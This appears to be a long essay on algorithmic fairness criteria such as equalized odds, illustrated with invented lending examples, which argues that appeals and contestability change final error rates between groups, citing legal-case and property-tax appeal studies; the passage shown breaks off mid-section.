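One common model weights each refusal of a good payer in inverse proportion to income, so a refusal at $25,000 counts 4.8 times as much as one at $120,000. If everyone in one group earned $25,000 and everyone in the other earned $120,000, a lender could refuse 5% of the poorer group's good payers and 24% of the richer group's and still have equal weighted error rates. Ramnarayan caps the weight because otherwise the lender might have to accept everyone with no income. The lender can equalise the weighted rates using the method of Hardt and colleagues, with income bracket as an additional group label, though finer brackets require more data.

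In this example, a bad loan again loses the lender as much as a good one earns, and that amount is one unit. If a wrongful refusal costs a good payer one unit in group A and two units in group B, the lender must refuse A's good payers twice as often as B's to equalise their average loss. The cheapest way to do this is to accept B's top three score bands, which leaves 12.5% of its good payers without loans, and to refuse 25% of A's good payers.

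Under equal opportunity, the lender met the rule by lending less in A. It can't do that under equalized odds, because refusing 50% of B's good payers would mean refusing everybody in A. It has to lend more in B, which raises the number of good payers with loans from 160 to 280 and the number of defaulters with loans from 40 to 320.

Ramnarayan notes that a loan a poor borrower cannot repay may trap them in debt, and says it is unclear how to weigh that harm. Equalising the impact of both kinds of error could also make decisions far less accurate. Because the criterion compares group totals, the lender can still refuse the poorest good payers within each group more often than the richest.

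### Setting thresholds by what applicants stand to lose

Long agrees that the cost of errors matters but rejects equality of any rate as the goal. In his view a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of each person it puts at risk, and a decision threshold is where that weighting happens. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the same kind of threshold for bail. If preventing a crime is worth twice what it costs to detain someone, a judge should detain people whose chance of offending is at least 50%. For lending, the rule is to accept an applicant whose chance of repaying is at least

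L / (L + G),

where G is how much better it is to lend than to refuse when the person would repay, and L is how much worse it is when the person would default.

A lender that considers only its own profit has L = 1 and G = 1, so its threshold is 50%. Adding the applicant's loss from a wrongful refusal raises G to 2 in group A and 3 in group B, which lowers the thresholds to 33% and 25%. The lender's decisions in group A don't change, because nobody there scores between 33% and 50%. In group B, it now accepts applicants in the 30% band.

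| Rule | Good payers refused (A / B) | Defaulters with loans (A / B) | Lender's profit | Loss to refused good payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, profit only | 100 / 160 | 100 / 40 | 420 | 420 |
| Equal opportunity | 250 / 160 | 36 / 40 | 334 | 570 |
| Equalized odds | 241 / 154 | 40 / 54 | 332 | 549 |
| Equalized financial impact | 125 / 40 | 89 / 320 | 246 | 205 |
| Thresholds set by interests | 100 / 40 | 100 / 320 | 260 | 180 |

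Long's approach leaves the good payers with the smallest loss. It also gives the lender slightly more profit than Ramnarayan's does, because it doesn't take loans away from group A to reach a required ratio. Equalized odds does badly here, though it would cut the good payers' loss to 143 units if bad loans cost half as much.

The last two rows depend on how much default costs the borrower, which nobody in the example has estimated. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that borrowers bear part of the cost of default through fees, penalties and damaged credit. If default costs a borrower in group B more than about 0.29 units, group B's threshold rises above 30% and the whole band is refused loans again. A lender that wants to act in applicants' interests needs to know how much both refusal and default harm them.

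Anyone weighing the harm of errors also has to decide whose interests count. Long leaves this question open for detention, asking whether judges may justifiably be more willing to detain irritating people whom fewer others would miss. In lending, the question is whether to count losses to dependants. If they count, a parent can get a loan that the lender refuses to a childless applicant with the same score. Group thresholds are a crude way to account for differences in harm, since some members of group B have savings and some members of group A have none.

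Long's main argument that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves uses the example of a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Most papers deserve an A in section 1 and a B in section 2. In both sections, one in five of the teacher's Bs is a mistake, but 10% of the students who deserve an A miss out in section 1 and 40% in section 2. Filbert, a student in section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there. Long argues that nobody can complain that a difference is unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

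In the lending example, a good payer in group B with a score of 30% is in Filbert's position under a single threshold, because the lender would have refused her in group A as well. But if other lenders are more willing to accept people from A, the same refusal would have harmed her less there. She then has a reason to prefer being in A, and by Long's own test she may have a complaint. This applies only to harm that comes from being in group B. If the refusal hurts her more just because she has no savings, being in A would not help, since she would have none there either.

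Filbert's case also assumes that the evidence about a person would be the same in either group. If the lender keeps thinner records on group B, a good payer there might have scored higher in group A, and the thinner records would partly explain the unequal error rates. Long allows for this by accepting that people can object to a procedure that is less accurate than it needs to be.

In his other example, which is harder to answer, Long imagines officials who use COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would mean setting a higher bar for Black defendants, so they would get less help than white defendants at the same risk. Requiring equal rates regardless of how the decision affects people can therefore hurt the group the requirement was meant to protect.

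He allows that error rates can matter indirectly. When a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further wrongful detention may do more damage than the last. The error rate then affects how much harm an error does, and therefore where the threshold should be set.

### Unequal error rates as a warning

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends using error rates as evidence about fairness. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do, which depends on how much harm mistakes would do. One of her examples is a doctor who treats a baby for rabies after a bat gets into the house, although infection is very unlikely, because missing it would be fatal.

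Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which she thinks should be the same in each group. She asks readers to imagine a court that convicts white defendants only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants when guilt is more likely than not. Everyone would call that discrimination. She argues that a standard of proof can be described either by the confidence it requires or by the balance of errors it accepts, as in the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If so, using a different balance for each group looks like using a different standard for each.

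Equalized odds guarantees equal ratios in Hellman's sense only when the ratios are between error rates. Blackstone's maxim is about numbers of people, and by that measure the lender's ratios differ between groups C and D. It makes one bad loan for every three wrongful refusals in C, and three bad loans for every four wrongful refusals in D.

Hellman then concedes much of Long's case. The balance of errors depends on who is in the group as well as on the standard the decision maker applies, so a difference between groups does not prove unfairness, but it is a reason to investigate. The records behind the base rates may be inaccurate, as arrest records can be, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If inferior schools led more Black students to leave early, and a system treats leaving school early as a sign of risk, it uses one injustice to justify another. Hellman calls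 this compounding injustice.

Hellman and Long disagree here. Suppose group B's base rate is 32% because employers shut its members out of good jobs. A lender following Long can use that information freely and change the threshold only if errors do more harm in B. Hellman thinks the history is itself a reason to hesitate, even if errors harm both groups equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a related view, held by Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King, that fairness means caring equally about each group and that unequal error ratios are initial evidence that someone does not.

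With one threshold, the lender's two error rates are equal in group A, but in group B the false negative rate is more than eight times the false positive rate. On Hellman's view, this mismatch is a warning, and the lender should check whether the default records are sound and ask why group B is poorer. If the lender adjusts its thresholds to meet equalized odds, the two groups' ratios match and the warning disappears, but the records and the history do not change.

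Hellman's first remedy is to reduce the harm an error does. She follows the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who suggests that a high-risk score should lead to support instead of jail, so that a wrong score does less damage. A lender could offer refused applicants a smaller loan or a quick second review. If that halved the harm from a wrongful refusal in group B, the group's loss under a single threshold would fall from 320 units to 160 with the same error rates. Hellman expects practical obstacles, because each kind of decision needs its own way of reducing the harm from mistakes and institutions resist changing how they respond to risk.

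## What happens to error rates when people contest decisions

A quick second review helps only the applicants who ask for it and persuade the reviewer, and some groups may manage that more often than others. That is the basis of an argument against relying on equal error rates at the first decision:

1. The first decision has the same false negative rate in every group.
2. Some wrongly refused applicants contest the refusal and win.
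3. The correction rate (the share of a group's mistaken refusals that a challenge overturns) differs between groups.
4. So the false negative rate of the final decision differs between groups.

Premise 1 holds by definition for any system that meets equalized odds. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, and both are false for a lender that never reconsiders its decisions. The conclusion follows arithmetically from the three premises unless the lender makes no mistakes. The argument does not establish which group ends up better off or whether the difference is unfair.

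The argument that equal error rates may not equalise outcomes once errors can be contested seems to have no single author. Hardt and colleagues did not make it. Their criterion covers the prediction, and their discussion of who should bear the burden of poor prediction concerns the lender's data. Ramnarayan came closest among early writers, but in his model the harm of an error depends on income, not on whether the applicant can get the error reversed. Long accepts that a difference in harm can justify different thresholds. A survey of fairness criteria, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), warns that equalized odds may not close the gap between groups and that the gap tends to grow over time. These points connect when an appeal comes between the decision and the harm.

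### The final false negative rate

The correction rate is the product of two shares. If 60% of wrongly refused applicants contest and 80% of those win, then 48% of the mistaken refusals disappear and 52% remain. So

final false negative rate = first false negative rate × (1 − correction rate).

Suppose two more groups, E and F, each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom would repay. The lender wrongly refuses 20% of the good payers in both groups. Because the base rates are the same, only appeals can make the groups' outcomes differ.

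| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers wrongly refused at first | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, contest | 60 (60%) | 20 (20%) |
| Of these, win | 48 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
| Correction rate | 48% | 10% |
| Good payers still refused | 52 | 90 |
| Final false negative rate | 10.4% | 18% |

Most of this gap comes from people in F who never contest their decisions. If they contested as often as people in E but won half the time, F's final rate would be 14%. If they contested at their current rate but won 80% of the time, it would be 16.8%.

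The gap between the final rates is the first rate times the difference between the correction rates, or 20% × 38 points = 7.6 points. A more accurate lender therefore leaves a smaller gap. If better data halved the first rate to 10%, the final rates would be 5.2% and 9%. But a good payer in F would still be 73% more likely than one in E to end up without a loan, because that ratio depends only on the correction rates.

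The difference can also be real but too small to matter. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines a reform that used an algorithm to make property-tax assessments more even between cheap and expensive homes. Owners of expensive homes appealed more often and gained more from appealing, which could have undone the reform. But the improvement was almost the same after appeals as in the values first mailed to owners. Premise 3 held there, and the first decision was still a good guide to the final one.

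### Appeals by people whom the lender rightly refused

People who would default can appeal too, and some of them will win. Each win turns a correct refusal into a false positive:

final false positive rate = first false positive rate + (1 − first false positive rate) × share who contest × share of those who win.

Suppose the lender at first accepts 10% of the people who would default, which is 50 of the 500 in each group. In group E, 30% of the 450 who are refused contest the decision and 10% of those challenges succeed, which adds 13.5 bad loans on average. In group F, only 10% contest and the same share of challenges succeed, which adds 4.5.

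| | Both groups before appeals | Group E after | Group F after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 89.6% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 45% | 51% | 46% |
| Share of accepted people who repay | 89% | 88% | 88% |

The lender now fails both conditions of equalized odds, and two groups that it treated identically at first have different chances of getting a loan. Accepted applicants in both groups still repay at the same rate, to the nearest percentage point. An auditor who checked only predictive parity, the test Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, would therefore miss the disparity.

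In lending, where a positive is an approved loan, appeals can only raise the true positive and false positive rates, because applicants appeal only denials. In bail decisions, by contrast, defendants contest high-risk labels, which the COMPAS literature counts as positives. A successful challenge therefore lowers the false positive rate if the defendant will not reoffend, and raises the false negative rate if they will.

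If a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, the 58 good loans and 18 bad ones added by these appeals bring the lender the profit of 40 good loans. There are 260 appeals, so the lender gains only if each hearing costs less than about 15% of what a good loan earns. A lender whose hearings cost more has a financial reason to discourage appeals, even though most successful appeals lead to good loans.

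### When unequal first decisions end up equal

Suppose instead that the lender wrongly refuses 15% of good payers in E and 25% in F, which violates equalized odds. F's members are better at contesting, perhaps because a local charity handles their appeals, and the correction rates are 10% in E and 46% in F. The final false negative rate is 13.5% in both groups (15% × 90% in E and 25% × 54% in F).

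So equal first rates are neither enough for equal final rates nor necessary for them. Whether this outcome is as good as one where the rates were equal throughout depends on what an appeal costs the person who makes it. Of 500 good payers in each group, 7.5 in E and 57.5 in F had to fight for a loan they should have had at once. If a refusal that stands costs $5,000, and one that the lender reverses still costs $1,000 in time and delay, the average loss per good payer is $690 in E and $790 in F. (Failed appeals would add to both figures.)

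### Contesting and recourse

An applicant who is refused a loan can contest the refusal as a mistake, or she can change her circumstances and apply again, which researchers call recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define the two by their starting assumptions. Recourse starts from a correct refusal, and the aim is to change both the decision and the fact behind it, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. Contesting starts from a refusal that was wrong about a fact that already holds.

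For example, a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. She can look for better-paid work if the lender recorded her income correctly, or send in payslips if it left out her second job.

Recourse doesn't lower the final false negative rate. If a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, and she works extra hours for a year to reach its threshold, this year's refusal is still an error, and she had to do the extra work because of it.

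Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that people who use advice on how to qualify next time cooperate with the institution, whereas people who contest a decision assume that the institution got it wrong. The institution may prefer that they don't find out how. People who contest also need different information. Useful advice covers things they can change, such as their savings, but evidence of discrimination usually covers things they can't, such as their race. An institution can therefore give good advice that doesn't help people contest its decisions.

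The other kind of information is hard to supply. An employer's software might favour white men even if it treats white applicants overall and male applicants overall the same as everyone else. To rule that out, someone has to test every combination of characteristics as well as each one alone. That means seven tests for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote also point out that developers must show that a model is reliable in general, but the person harmed by a particular decision has to find the error in it. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his condition did not affect his work. Another applicant with the same test result and the same explanation might have no such reports, and so be unable to make a case against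 the rejection.

### Where a challenge can fail

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can break down, from never learning the reason for a decision to winning and getting no correction. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) studies how Australian law lets people challenge government decisions. That process starts a step earlier, with telling the person about the decision and how to seek a review.

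| Step | What the person needs | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | to learn of the decision and how to challenge it | a platform offers appeals but gives no instructions |
| Reason | to know why | a lender refuses without giving a reason |
| Evidence | to check whether the reason is true | a lender cites "insufficient credit history" but shows neither the record nor similar cases |
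| Forum | someone who will hear the challenge | a platform removes a post and has no appeals process |
| Standard | to know what would count as winning | reviewers decide however they like |
| Remedy | an actual correction | a credit bureau admits an error and leaves the record as it was |

A person has to get through all six steps, so small disadvantages multiply. If 90% of a group's wrongly refused members get past each step, 53% get a correction. If 80% do, only 26% get one. A ten-point difference at each step, which might look minor in a study of one step, roughly halves the correction rate.

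Some people never contest a decision. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of social media users by the researcher Sarah Myers West, in which 245 chose not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and some because they expected no answer. Others complete a challenge but gain little. In Australia, a tribunal that reviews the merits of a decision can replace it, but a court that finds the decision unlawful can only order the original decision maker to decide again.

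Institutions also make challenges harder. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) sorts their responses into types, including denying responsibility, restricting the ways to complain and conceding slowly. Its cases include some large victories for challengers. One American state replaced an algorithm in 2019 after a federal court found that the state had violated due process, and a 2017 settlement required a state to replace its tool and improve appeal rights. Wins like these mostly change later initial decisions, so they also help people who would never have appealed, whereas an individual appeal helps only the person who brings it.

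### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart tried to find out how much the evidence step matters by collecting 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries. In each, an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone. The disputes cover employment, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. A challenge counted as a success if it led to a judgment or court order for the challenger, a regulator's finding against the defendant, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 168 disputes, 120 had ended.

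| Challenger's access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Partial (the system's outputs, or patterns in them) | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Full (inputs, outputs, and the system's logic or similar cases) | 45 | 6 | 88% |

Full access looks slightly worse than partial access because of the platform cases. In all six full-access failures, the challengers had examined the platform's algorithm in detail and lost anyway, because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Where no such shield applied, challengers with evidence won about 97% of the time. (Stewart's counts of the remaining failures differ by one or two between parts of the paper, which doesn't change the result.)

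Eric Loomis challenged the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing, but he could neither verify the score nor compare his treatment with that of similar defendants. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the program's use in 2016. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law could compare outcomes across applicants to the tutoring company iTutorGroup. It alleged that the company's software filtered out older people, and won a $365,000 settlement.

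Explanations made little difference to whether challengers won. Among those with evidence, between 92% and 94% won, whether the organisation had explained itself well, partly or not at all. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

The 9% and 97% figures do not isolate the effect of evidence. Lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, and people drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges these problems and says the figures cannot show whether giving people access would change outcomes.

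Some of the link between evidence and success may also come from how Stewart coded borderline cases. Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general, but good cases tend to contain specific claims anyway. Stewart also coded every case alone, though a recheck of 50 cases two weeks later gave the same answer on evidence in 47. The 9% rests on eleven cases, because 17 of the 28 cases without access were still open.

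The formula for the final false negative rate uses the success rate among all wrongly refused people who contest. Hardly any of them go to court, so the 97% success rate should not be used in the formula.

The study is more useful for premise 3. Government agencies and public-interest organisations obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. Private lawyers brought 25 resolved cases, excluding the platform cases. They did not obtain evidence in eight of these, and only one of the eight succeeded. If getting evidence depends on who backs the challenger, a group with fewer backers can have a lower correction rate even when its complaints are just as sound.

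### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Evidence about a contested decision doesn't always settle whether it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make a lender reverse a refusal by its own standards, and they distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is wrong about the person if she would have repaid, and wrong on the data if her true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender uses, is above the lender's threshold.

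A decision that is wrong about a person is often still justified by the data. If the lender's score in the earlier example was the best estimate its data allowed, then the refusals of all 160 good payers in group B were justified in this sense, and none of them could have won an appeal by finding a flaw in the records or the model.

Standard explanations help even less. Suppose a tool that explains the model shows that asking for a bigger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such an oddity shows that the model is wrong about someone similar to her, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about her.

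They argue that three kinds of evidence can do more. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender's method, run 100 times with different arbitrary settings, produces 70 models that would refuse an applicant and 30 that would accept her. Whichever decision is right on the data, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This is a weaker ground for appeal than it looks, because the 70 may be right. It is strongest when the models split almost evenly and the lender has no good reason to trust the one it happened to pick.

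Decisions based on incorrect data are more straightforward to contest. A court judgment against someone with the same name can end up in an applicant's file. If she can prove the mistake, and the lender's model would accept her with the corrected data, the lender can keep rejecting her only if it doubts its own model. To make this argument, she has to see her file and be able to run the model on the corrected data.

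The last kind of evidence is new information that the model never considered, such as the drafts a student uses to answer an accusation of cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible predictions never get worse on average when they use more information, so a decision maker has reason to listen. In practice the lender seldom has a model that covers the new facts, so the applicant has to explain why they matter, and the outcome depends on negotiation. Only this kind of evidence could have helped group B's 160, and it is the kind that most benefits people who argue well and keep records.

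Appeals cannot correct every mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a loan applicant who would later win the lottery and repay, although all the evidence at the time of the decision counts against them. The highest possible correction rate is therefore below 100%, and it would be lower in a group whose members are paid in cash or have few documents to show.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and require only the first for a decision to count as contestable. By that standard, the odd explanation about the bigger loan might be enough to get the applicant a review. If a lender demands conclusive proof before reopening a file, the applicant loses that chance, and some wrongly refused people will never contest.

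### Applying equalized odds to the final decision

Equalized odds by definition compares a decision with the truth, so a regulator can apply it to the decision that stands after appeals. The decisions about groups E and F would then fail the test, as they should. The argument here is therefore against checking only the first decision, not against the goal of equal error rates.

Error rates after appeals are hard to measure. A regulator would have to count the applicants who would repay but still have no loan, and appeals reveal a lender's mistakes only about people who contest its decisions.

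Relying on the appeals record can be worse than having no figures at all. Suppose an auditor counts everyone who repaid a loan as a good payer, whether they got the loan at first or on appeal. E has 448 good payers by this count, of whom the lender initially refused 48 (10.7%). F has 410, of whom it initially refused 10 (2.4%). The auditor would conclude that the first decision was over four times as harsh on E, when it was equally harsh on both groups and F ended up worse off. The final false negative rate would appear to be zero in both groups, because the lender has already corrected every mistake it knows about. If the lender lowered its bar for E in response, the real gap would widen.

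The objection is stronger where the correct answer becomes known whether or not anyone complains. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends equalized odds for such settings, such as disease prediction. A missed illness usually becomes apparent later, even in patients who never questioned the result. In lending, the matched mortgage applications that Elzayn and colleagues used would recover some of the missing cases.

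A regulator that required equal error rates after appeals would also face a practical problem. The lender controls its own threshold, but applicants decide whether to appeal and courts may decide who wins. To keep the final error rates equal, the lender would have to predict appeals and their outcomes, and adjust its first decisions whenever either changed.

Long would object to the goal itself. He proposes reserving the word "bias" for scores that mean different things in different groups and for badly chosen thresholds, because almost every prediction produces unequal error rates somewhere. On this view, the gap between 10.4% and 18% does not by itself show bias. But by his test, a good payer in F may have a complaint if the lender sends its appeal instructions only in E's language, because she would have had a better chance in E.

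### Judging the whole decision system

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution, the people it judges and the society around them. He therefore rejects the choice between assessing fairness at the first decision and at the final one. He calls it "effectively a category error" to ask whether the algorithm is fair by looking at its statistics.

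One of his examples closely resembles the argument about appeals, except that the disparity comes from judges' decisions. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though releases rose about equally for both groups within any one county. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones.

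Narayanan also thinks that much of the harm people attribute to biased algorithms comes from the lack of an appeals process. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal led the cabinet to resign in 2021. He finds that decision makers are more willing to correct a statistical disparity than to add a proper appeals process, partly because appeals require staff and automation was meant to reduce staffing.

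Arvind Narayanan accepts that error rates mean something. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, he, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt treat all such measures as at best diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, never as constraints a system must satisfy. Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper that proposed equalized odds.

The example of groups E and F supports the view that equal error rates are a poor constraint, since the lender met the criterion exactly and still left 38 more good payers without loans in F than in E. It gives less support to Narayanan's claim that an algorithm's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. For wrongful refusals the relationship is exact, so if the correction rates stay the same, halving the first false negative rate halves the final one in both groups. An investigator needs both the first rate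 and the correction rate to calculate the final one.

Accuracy and ease of appeal can also conflict. Narayanan suggests that a small gain in accuracy might not be worthwhile if it made a model harder to interpret, and so made oversight and appeals much more expensive. Applicants face a similar trade-off. Suppose a more accurate but more opaque system cut wrongful refusals from 20% to 18% in both groups, but its opacity lowered the correction rate from 48% to 40% in E and from 10% to 8% in F. E's final false negative rate would rise from 10.4% to 10.8%. F's would fall from 18% to 16.6%, because F's applicants rarely won appeals before the change and so would lose little when appeals got harder.

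## Evidence on who contests mistakes and who wins

Researchers have studied appeals at few if any institutions that tuned their decisions to equalized odds. The appeal records therefore can't be used to test the whole argument, but they are relevant to the premise that correction rates differ between groups.

A group can fall behind at three stages. Fewer of its members may challenge mistakes, fewer of those who do may win, and those who win may recover less of what they lost. To calculate the share of mistakes that are corrected, a researcher also has to identify the mistakes nobody contested.

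Property tax comes closest to providing evidence on both the mistakes people contest and the ones they don't. An American county assessor estimates the market value of each home, and the owner pays tax in proportion to the estimate. An owner whose estimate is too high pays too much and can appeal. If the home then sells, the price shows roughly how wrong the estimate was, whether or not the owner appealed. A lender has no comparable way to check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

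### The assessment gap

Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, compared property assessments with sale prices across most of the United States. They linked almost seven million sales from 2005 to 2016 to assessments from the same year, and took the seller's race from federal mortgage records. For each sale they calculated the assessment ratio, the assessed value divided by the price.

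A ratio is hard to interpret by itself, because many places deliberately assess homes at a fraction of their value. Avenancio-León and Howard therefore compared only homes that sold in the same year and owed tax to the same set of governments. Among those homes, the average ratio should be the same for every group of owners.

Assessed value relative to market value was 12.7% higher for Black owners than for white owners, and 9.8% higher for Black and Hispanic owners combined. Because tax bills are based on assessments, the median Black or Hispanic owner paid an extra $300 to $390 a year for the same public services.

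Just over half of the racial gap in assessments comes from differences between neighbourhoods. Assessors' models value a house's own features, such as its bathrooms, fairly accurately, but adjust too little for its surroundings. Homes in areas that buyers avoid are therefore assessed too high, and because of segregation, Black and Hispanic owners are more likely to live in those areas.

The rest of the gap, 5% to 6%, is between owners of different races within the same block group, a census area of about 1,200 people. This part is harder to explain because assessors rarely know an owner's race and differences between the houses do not account for it. Lower sale prices do not account for it either, since Black and Hispanic owners' homes sold for 2% to 3% more than expected. Avenancio-León and Howard suspected that appeals were part of the explanation.

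### Appeals in Cook County, 2002 to 2015

They knew of no national record of appeals, so they used records from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. They compared owners in the same block group in the same year.

| Stage | County average | Black owners compared with white neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Filed an appeal that year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Won, among those who filed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
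| Size of the cut, among those who won | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

The results were similar for Black and Hispanic owners combined. An earlier version of *The Assessment Gap* counts 3.4 million appeals in the county's records, but the comparison by race covers only 617,157 appeals by owners whose race is known.

The gaps in filing, winning and the size of the cut are each small, but they multiply. If the county averages are a fair guide to white owners, appeals cut a white owner's assessment by 1.18% in an average year (14.6% × 67.4% × 12.0%) and a Black owner's by 1.01%, which is about 14% less. About half of that difference comes from filing, and the rest comes about equally from winning and the size of the cut. Avenancio-León and Howard estimate directly that one year of appeals widens the assessment gap by 0.20 percentage points.

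These figures cover all owners, not just those whose assessments were too high, so they don't measure how often errors were corrected. An owner with an accurate assessment could file and win a cut, and that would count as a success in the records.

Black owners' shortfall in appeals is probably larger for genuine mistakes. Their assessment ratios in Cook County were about 5% higher than those of their white neighbours. If people appealed in proportion to the error, Black owners would have appealed more often than white owners, but they appealed less often. Avenancio-León and Howard also cite earlier work on Cook County by the economist Daniel McMillen, who found that appeals made assessments more uniform overall but shifted the tax burden towards cheaper homes, largely because the owners with the highest ratios seldom appealed.

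Based on county averages, about 9.8% of all owners won some cut to their assessment in a given year, compared with about 8.8% of Black owners. In the invented example of groups E and F, appeals corrected 48% of mistakes in one group and 10% in the other. Cook County's records support a difference in the same direction but a much smaller one, and the county's system corrects few assessments for anyone.

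A national test found a similar pattern. Avenancio-León and Howard followed individual homes as they changed hands. The same home's assessment ratio was about 0.8% higher under a Black or Hispanic owner than under a white one, and 0.3% higher when only Black owners were compared with white ones. Both figures cover only two or three rounds of assessment and are well below the 5% to 6% that appeals might help to explain. In the earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that appeals may not be the only cause.

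### Why owners do not appeal

Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, start from a simple condition. An owner appeals if

chance of winning × tax saved by winning > cost of appealing,

where the cost includes the time and worry of working out how to do it. Any of the three terms can differ between groups. The tax saved, for example, depends on the value of the home. Chicago's tax rate on homes was about 1.69% in 2022, so cutting an assessment by 10% would save about $340 a year on a $200,000 home and $845 on a $500,000 home. The owner of the cheaper home has less reason to appeal against the same percentage error.

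To find out which term matters, Holz and colleagues ran an experiment with homeowners in Indianapolis. They sent 80,000 invitations to an online survey in April 2022 and another 80,000 a year later, and 1,844 people took part. Of the Black and Hispanic participants, 40% had known they could appeal, compared with 64% of the others.

Holz and colleagues then assigned participants at random to four groups. The control group got only a reminder of their right to appeal. The information group learned that 73% of appeals in the county succeeded and that successful appeals cut taxes by 22% on average. The guide group also got a walkthrough in which they chose a comparable home as evidence and ended up with a completed form. The guarantee group got all of this and, if they filed, a one-in-four chance of being guaranteed at least $75. If the county cut a lottery winner's tax by less than that, the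 researchers paid the difference.

The approximate shares who went on to file were as follows.

| Group | Black and Hispanic owners | Other owners |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6% | 7% |
| Information | 8% | 13% |
| Guide | 36% | 41% |
| Guarantee | 50% | 40% |

The guide had by far the largest effect, which suggests that the main obstacle for everyone was not knowing how to appeal. In the control group, Black and Hispanic owners were 24 percentage points more likely than others to say they wanted to appeal, but no more likely to appeal. The guide reduced the share of owners who wanted to appeal but didn't, by 28 points among Black and Hispanic owners and by 11 points among others.

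Only the guarantee, not the guide, closed the gap in filing. Holz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Black and Hispanic owners expected the county to discriminate. Owners who believe the average figures should expect to save much more than $75, so the guarantee adds little for them. It adds more for owners who expect the county to turn them down regardless of the average, because the researchers pay whatever the county decides. The effect did not depend on home value, education, prior knowledge of appeals or attitude to risk.

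The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A one-in-four chance of $75 is worth at most $18.75, which is a small sum to persuade an extra 14% of people to file. The numbers are small too. Only 82 of the control group were Black or Hispanic, so their 6% filing rate is five people, and each of the other three groups had about 70 Black and Hispanic members. The gap in the control group could easily be chance. (In the year before the experiment, Holz and colleagues put the gap in filing at 45%.)

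Women in the control group also filed less often than men, 4.8% against 8.4%, but apparently for a different reason. Learning how often appeals succeed and how much they save raised women's filing rate by 11 percentage points and had no clear effect on men's, so the women seem to have underestimated what they stood to gain.

### Who won in Indianapolis

More filing led to more tax cuts for only some owners. Among the 983 people who took part in 2022, the guide and the guarantee roughly doubled the share of white and other non-minority owners who had won a reduction by the following March, but made no detectable difference to the share of Black and Hispanic owners who had. Wins rose clearly among men but not among women.

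Weak cases do not seem to explain this. Participants who got the guide picked their evidence from five comparable homes, and Black and Hispanic owners made similar choices to the others, if anything slightly safer ones. Holz and colleagues conclude that the county treated similar appeals differently, and that more appeals could therefore widen the gap in tax bills.

That conclusion is premature, because the county had settled only about a third of the 2022 appeals by then. Black and Hispanic owners who appealed were about 20% less likely to have received a decision. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, some of the missing wins may only be delayed. The experiment also did not establish whose assessments were too high, so it can't distinguish justified appeals that failed from weak ones.

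Burtch and Zentner (2024) used generative AI to analyse property tax appeal hearings and found gender bias.

### How assessors answer a request for help

Holz and colleagues also tested the assessors. They wrote to 410 county assessors in several states, posing as homeowners who wanted to know how to appeal. Each assessor received six emails, sent under first names typical of white, Black and Hispanic men and women. In half of the emails, the owner claimed to have evidence, such as a recent appraisal, that the assessment was too high.

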